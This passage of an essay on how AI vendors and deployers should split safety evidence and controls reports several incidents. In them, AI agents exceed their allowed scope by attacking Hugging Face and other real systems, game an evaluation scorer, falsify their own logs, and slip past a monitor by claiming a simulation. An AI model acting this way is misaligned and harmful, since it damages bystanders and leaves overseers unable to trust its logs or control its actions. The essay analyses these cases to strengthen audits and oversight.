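That exemption supports the common objection that lists of deployer duties let vendors shift the blame. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to move liability to users. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, replies that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

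Leong is right about obvious limits, but the employer's case is different. A vendor could assign it a review that no recruiter has time to do, and blame the recruiter for each wrong rejection. Dropping the list wouldn't help, because the vendor's claim would still depend on the review and the employer wouldn't know. It would be better to require the vendor to show that ordinary deployers can operate each control before its safety claim may rely on it. A feasibility test could ask:

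| Question | Answer for the recruiter's review |
|---|---|
| Does the deployer have the information it needs? | Only if the tool shows why it ranked an applicant low and what mistakes it tends to make |
| Does it have the time, skill and authority? | At three minutes each, 5,000 reviews take 250 hours a month, and one recruiter works about 160 |
| Does the control work well enough in ordinary use? | Unknown until someone plants wrong rejections and counts how many the recruiters catch |
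| Would anyone notice if it stopped working? | Only if the tool records how long each review took and what the recruiter changed |
| Does the deployer want it to work? | Mostly, though the employer also wants to fill its vacancies cheaply |

The vendor should run the test with several deployers, including small ones, because a company with one recruiter may fail a test that a bank with a large compliance department passes easily.

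The provider doesn't always have to take over the whole control after a failed answer. In this case the software company could limit the tool to 3,200 recommended rejections a month, which one recruiter can review in 160 hours, and leave people to sort the other applications without it. Anthropic saves reviewers' time in another way, by waiving human review for a few decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, so that staff can concentrate on decisions that could hurt someone.

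Responsibility for a control should return to the provider when deployers commonly fail to operate it and the provider could do so more reliably for all of them, as was true of sign-ins at Snowflake. If neither can make the control work, the provider has to withdraw its safety claim for that use.

When the deployer is the one likely to do harm, the vendor should keep the control itself. EU law now takes this approach to AI systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not put such a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards if those images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A ban in the usage policy would hardly count as an adequate safeguard, because it would rely on the people who want the images to obey it.

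## Risks that cannot be divided between vendor and deployer

The hospital and the vendor could divide the evidence for the discharge summaries because both wanted the summaries to be right and each controlled part of the work. But a model can cause harm before it has any deployer, and some deployers intend to cause harm. Even when both parties act honestly, their division can depend on a condition that turns out not to hold, or leave out the people who are harmed.

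### Harm before there is a customer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task made impossible by a mistake in the test. The attacking agents seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

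No deployer was involved in the incident. The agents weren't working for a customer, and Hugging Face was a bystander. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI's managers had signed an assertion that week, like the one in a SOC report, that the tests were contained, they would have believed it even though it was false.

Such risks belong wholly in the vendor's part of the evidence, but a SOC 2 report has no place for them because it covers only the service the vendor sells. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside assurance of AI developers consists mostly of tests of particular model abilities and security reports such as SOC 2. It largely leaves out what developers do with their own models before release.

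Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors who report to the board could fill the gap by examining the model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards, while findings about who may approve a release last longer. Internal auditors can see more than outsiders, but the company pays them, so the vendor's part needs outside examiners as well.

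Vendors have given outside assessors access before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing vendors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The pilot covered one month, ending on 16 March. Less than four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in experiments that hadn't started when the pilot ended. An annual report would be too slow for evidence about vendors' internal agents.

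For the most severe harms, the vendor's part may well be larger than the deployer's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) as less likely in customers' use than in the company's internal use. The report covers the situation on 15 July, when Anthropic had not released its most capable model, so deployers could not have operated controls on it.

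The July attack also casts doubt on the logs that auditors usually assume are true. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. METR had only a few weeks to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

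A clinician can sign a summary without reading it but usually can't rewrite the hospital's log, whereas an agent with broad access to a company's systems might be able to rewrite the logs of its own actions. The vendor therefore has to store those logs where the agent can't change them, and the auditor has to test that protection before relying on the logs.

### Conditions that nobody checked

A vendor's safety claim depends on conditions of use, and a stated condition may be false. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

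In its first account, published in July, Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the evaluations. An accountant would recognize this situation, in which a company relies on a control at its subcontractor but the two have different understandings of what each has done.

One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed the transcripts of that test. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

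The false condition may also have made the model less careful. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness, but acknowledges that the statement about internet access may also have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real. When Anthropic later tried new monitoring software on the incident, it found that one type of monitor would have missed it by accepting the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

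Anthropic responded by verifying conditions instead of declaring them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices the company has asked outside testers to commit to if they work with unreleased models with reduced security safeguards. By default, the tester runs the exercise without internet access and verifies the configuration before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape under close supervision, confirms that the exercise has a solution, and monitors each run as it happens.

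Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims like "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but the claim would then be false and mislead anyone who relies on it.

Lists of deployer controls could adopt the same rule. "The model receives only adults' records" is a claim about the hospital's system that a software update could make false. It would be better to require the hospital to submit a test record for an invented child every week and confirm that the filter blocks it. The test takes a few minutes and documents the result, and the hospital would discover a broken filter within a week instead of at the next annual audit.

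However, people can verify only the conditions they thought to list, and a model may behave badly even when every listed condition is true. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, so a check of the connection would have found it as they intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

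That case lacked evidence of how the model behaves with an open connection. The vendor has to supply this evidence, which is hard to produce. Anthropic built a simulated version of the earlier incident. In it, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% means for real systems, and deployers should be too.

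### When the deployer is the danger

A complementary user entity control (CUEC) depends on the customer wanting the provider's objective met. A criminal group that rents a model to write malicious software won't filter out that software, even if the vendor clearly lists filtering as a customer control.

In the formula for the discharge summaries, *N* × *p* × (1 − *c* × *d*), a malicious customer sets *c*, the share of outputs that somebody checks, to zero. All *N* × *p* harmful outputs then get past the deployer's controls. For this kind of harm, the vendor alone has to make *p*, the share of outputs that are harmful, low enough.

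Auditing deployers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 10 of a vendor's 10,000 deployers are malicious and the vendor has 300 audited at random. The sample has about a 26% chance of including at least one of the 10. A clean result does show that few deployers are failing, which is useful if the worry is medication errors. But a single deployer could cause a disaster with a biological weapon, and one planning to do so can hide the evidence before the auditor arrives.

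Vendors seem to encounter such customers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". Because he says "potential", it is unclear how many of these attempts were serious, but a vendor has to act before it knows.

The vendor can run the controls itself. Anthropic, for example, releases its models to the general public with classifiers, programs that examine the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity in real time. They work whether or not the customer cooperates, and an auditor can test them by sending harmful requests. However, Gomez and colleagues point out that classifiers and refusals both let some harmful requests through, and that assurance about them weakens as attackers improve their techniques.

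Classifiers also protect only the copies of the model that the vendor runs. Anyone who steals the model's files, or downloads them after the vendor publishes them, can run the model without the classifiers. The vendor can still train a published model to refuse, but a capable user may be able to train the refusals away. The vendor's safety claim about malicious users then has to rest mostly on what the model is unable to do.

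Some honest customers need a model without the usual safeguards, for example to find security flaws before criminals do. Anthropic supplies Claude Mythos 5 to certain partners without its cyber safeguards, and said in August that it was writing practices for them. Those partners' own controls matter a great deal, so the vendor has to identify the partners and check their controls before giving them access.

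If the deployer is honest but one of its users isn't, the deployer's controls are worth having, and both the deployer and the vendor should provide evidence. A company that offers a writing assistant can verify its users' identities and close an account, while the vendor may notice the same suspicious request arriving through several products.

### People outside the contract

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and neither did the owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack mentions other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used. Patients and job applicants similarly have no contract with the model vendor and no way to insist that a deployer operate its controls.

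Patients can't check the evidence either, because SOC 2 reports are restricted. A patient could learn from the public version, SOC 3, that an auditor was satisfied, but it leaves out the auditor's tests, and Bourke notes that it also describes the system in less detail.

Details withheld from a public summary can change a careful reader's conclusion, even if most patients wouldn't read a table of test results. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. After reading Anthropic's internal version of the report, they thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the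 public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favourably. The public learned of this because Anthropic let the reviewers publish their review unredacted, although it had the right to redact or veto it.

About two weeks later, the public got much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, though an outsider can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to state whether they depended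 on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's conclusions were useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

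Brundage and colleagues would have an independent examiner read everything, publish a conclusion, and state what is missing and whether it mattered. This would inform outsiders better than SOC 3 does. They would also give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Giving it to a regulator would help people who have no contract more than a summary on a website does, because a regulator can act on their behalf.

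Outsiders still have to trust the examiner. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Accountants can keep their working papers private because they broadly agree on how to test an access control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to check whether the examiner's method was sound. A redacted review may be enough for a hospital choosing a vendor this month, but it would do little to improve the methods.

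The examiner may also depend on the company for more than payment. METR took no fee for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few audit firms are as open about wanting to be invited back. The only sure remedy is a rule that doesn't let the company decide whether to invite the examiner.

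### A model with no fixed list of uses

ARC, the Treasury office that pays other agencies' bills, could list its customers' tasks because it had 22 objectives to derive them from. A general-purpose model has no such set of objectives. One customer might use it to draft discharge summaries, another to rank job applicants and a third to write software for robots, and each use needs different controls. If the vendor wrote one list for all of them, it would probably give advice as general as ATPI's, that customers should understand and comply with their contracts.

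The vendor can't test every use either. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope, and its pre-release tests did not show how Claude Mythos 5 would behave in one. Anthropic has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

The vendor can instead limit its claim to named uses, as in the hospital example, where the claim covered adults on general medical wards. Each named use has its own objective, error rate and list of deployer controls. A deployer with a different use is not covered by the claim and has to gather its own evidence or do without the model.

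This gives the vendor a reason to name only a few easy uses while still selling the model for everything else. One remedy would be to publish the share of the model's requests that fall under the named uses. If the share is 5%, readers would know that the vendor's evidence doesn't apply to the other 95%. The figure would be rough, because vendors can't always tell what a request is for.

A claim about an agent that chooses its own steps has to specify the permitted actions as well as the use. Anthropic's security tests had a narrow purpose, but Claude still attacked real companies, even though Anthropic found no evidence that it had any goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic now asks testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and network connections are allowed. Deployers should do the same and, where possible, use software outside the model to block everything else.

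Some claims have to hold for every use, named or not. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever use their account is registered for. The vendor is also better placed than any single deployer to notice harms that add up across many deployments, such as a slight bias shared by thousands of employers' recruitment tools.

### Sorting the risks

A risk belongs to the vendor alone if no deployer control could prevent the harm, or if nobody could trust the deployer to operate one. It belongs to the deployer alone if the harm could happen even with a faultless model and the vendor cannot stop it. All other risks are shared. All three kinds of risk can harm outsiders, so the possibility of such harm affects who should be able to see the evidence but doesn't determine who has to produce it.

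| Risk | Who provides the evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model attacks outsiders during the vendor's own tests or internal use | Vendor only | No deployer exists |
| A thief copies the model's files | Vendor only, with its cloud host as subcontractor | The thief can run the model without anyone's safeguards |
| A customer sets out to use the model for an attack | Vendor only | The customer won't operate a control against itself |
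| An honest deployer's user misuses the model | Shared | The deployer knows its users, and the vendor can see patterns across deployers |
| The model makes medication errors that clinicians miss | Shared | The vendor knows the errors and the hospital has the clinicians, so they have to test together |
| An agent can reach systems that the safety claim assumes it can't | Shared | The vendor knows which limits matter, and the deployer has to verify them |
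| A deployer puts the model to a use that nobody tested | Shared | The deployer knows about the new use first, and the vendor knows what its tests covered |
| A former employee can still read patients' summaries in the hospital's records | Deployer only | The vendor doesn't know who has left and doesn't run the records system |
| The hospital sends a correct summary to the wrong doctor | Deployer only | The model did its part, and the vendor has no role in delivery |
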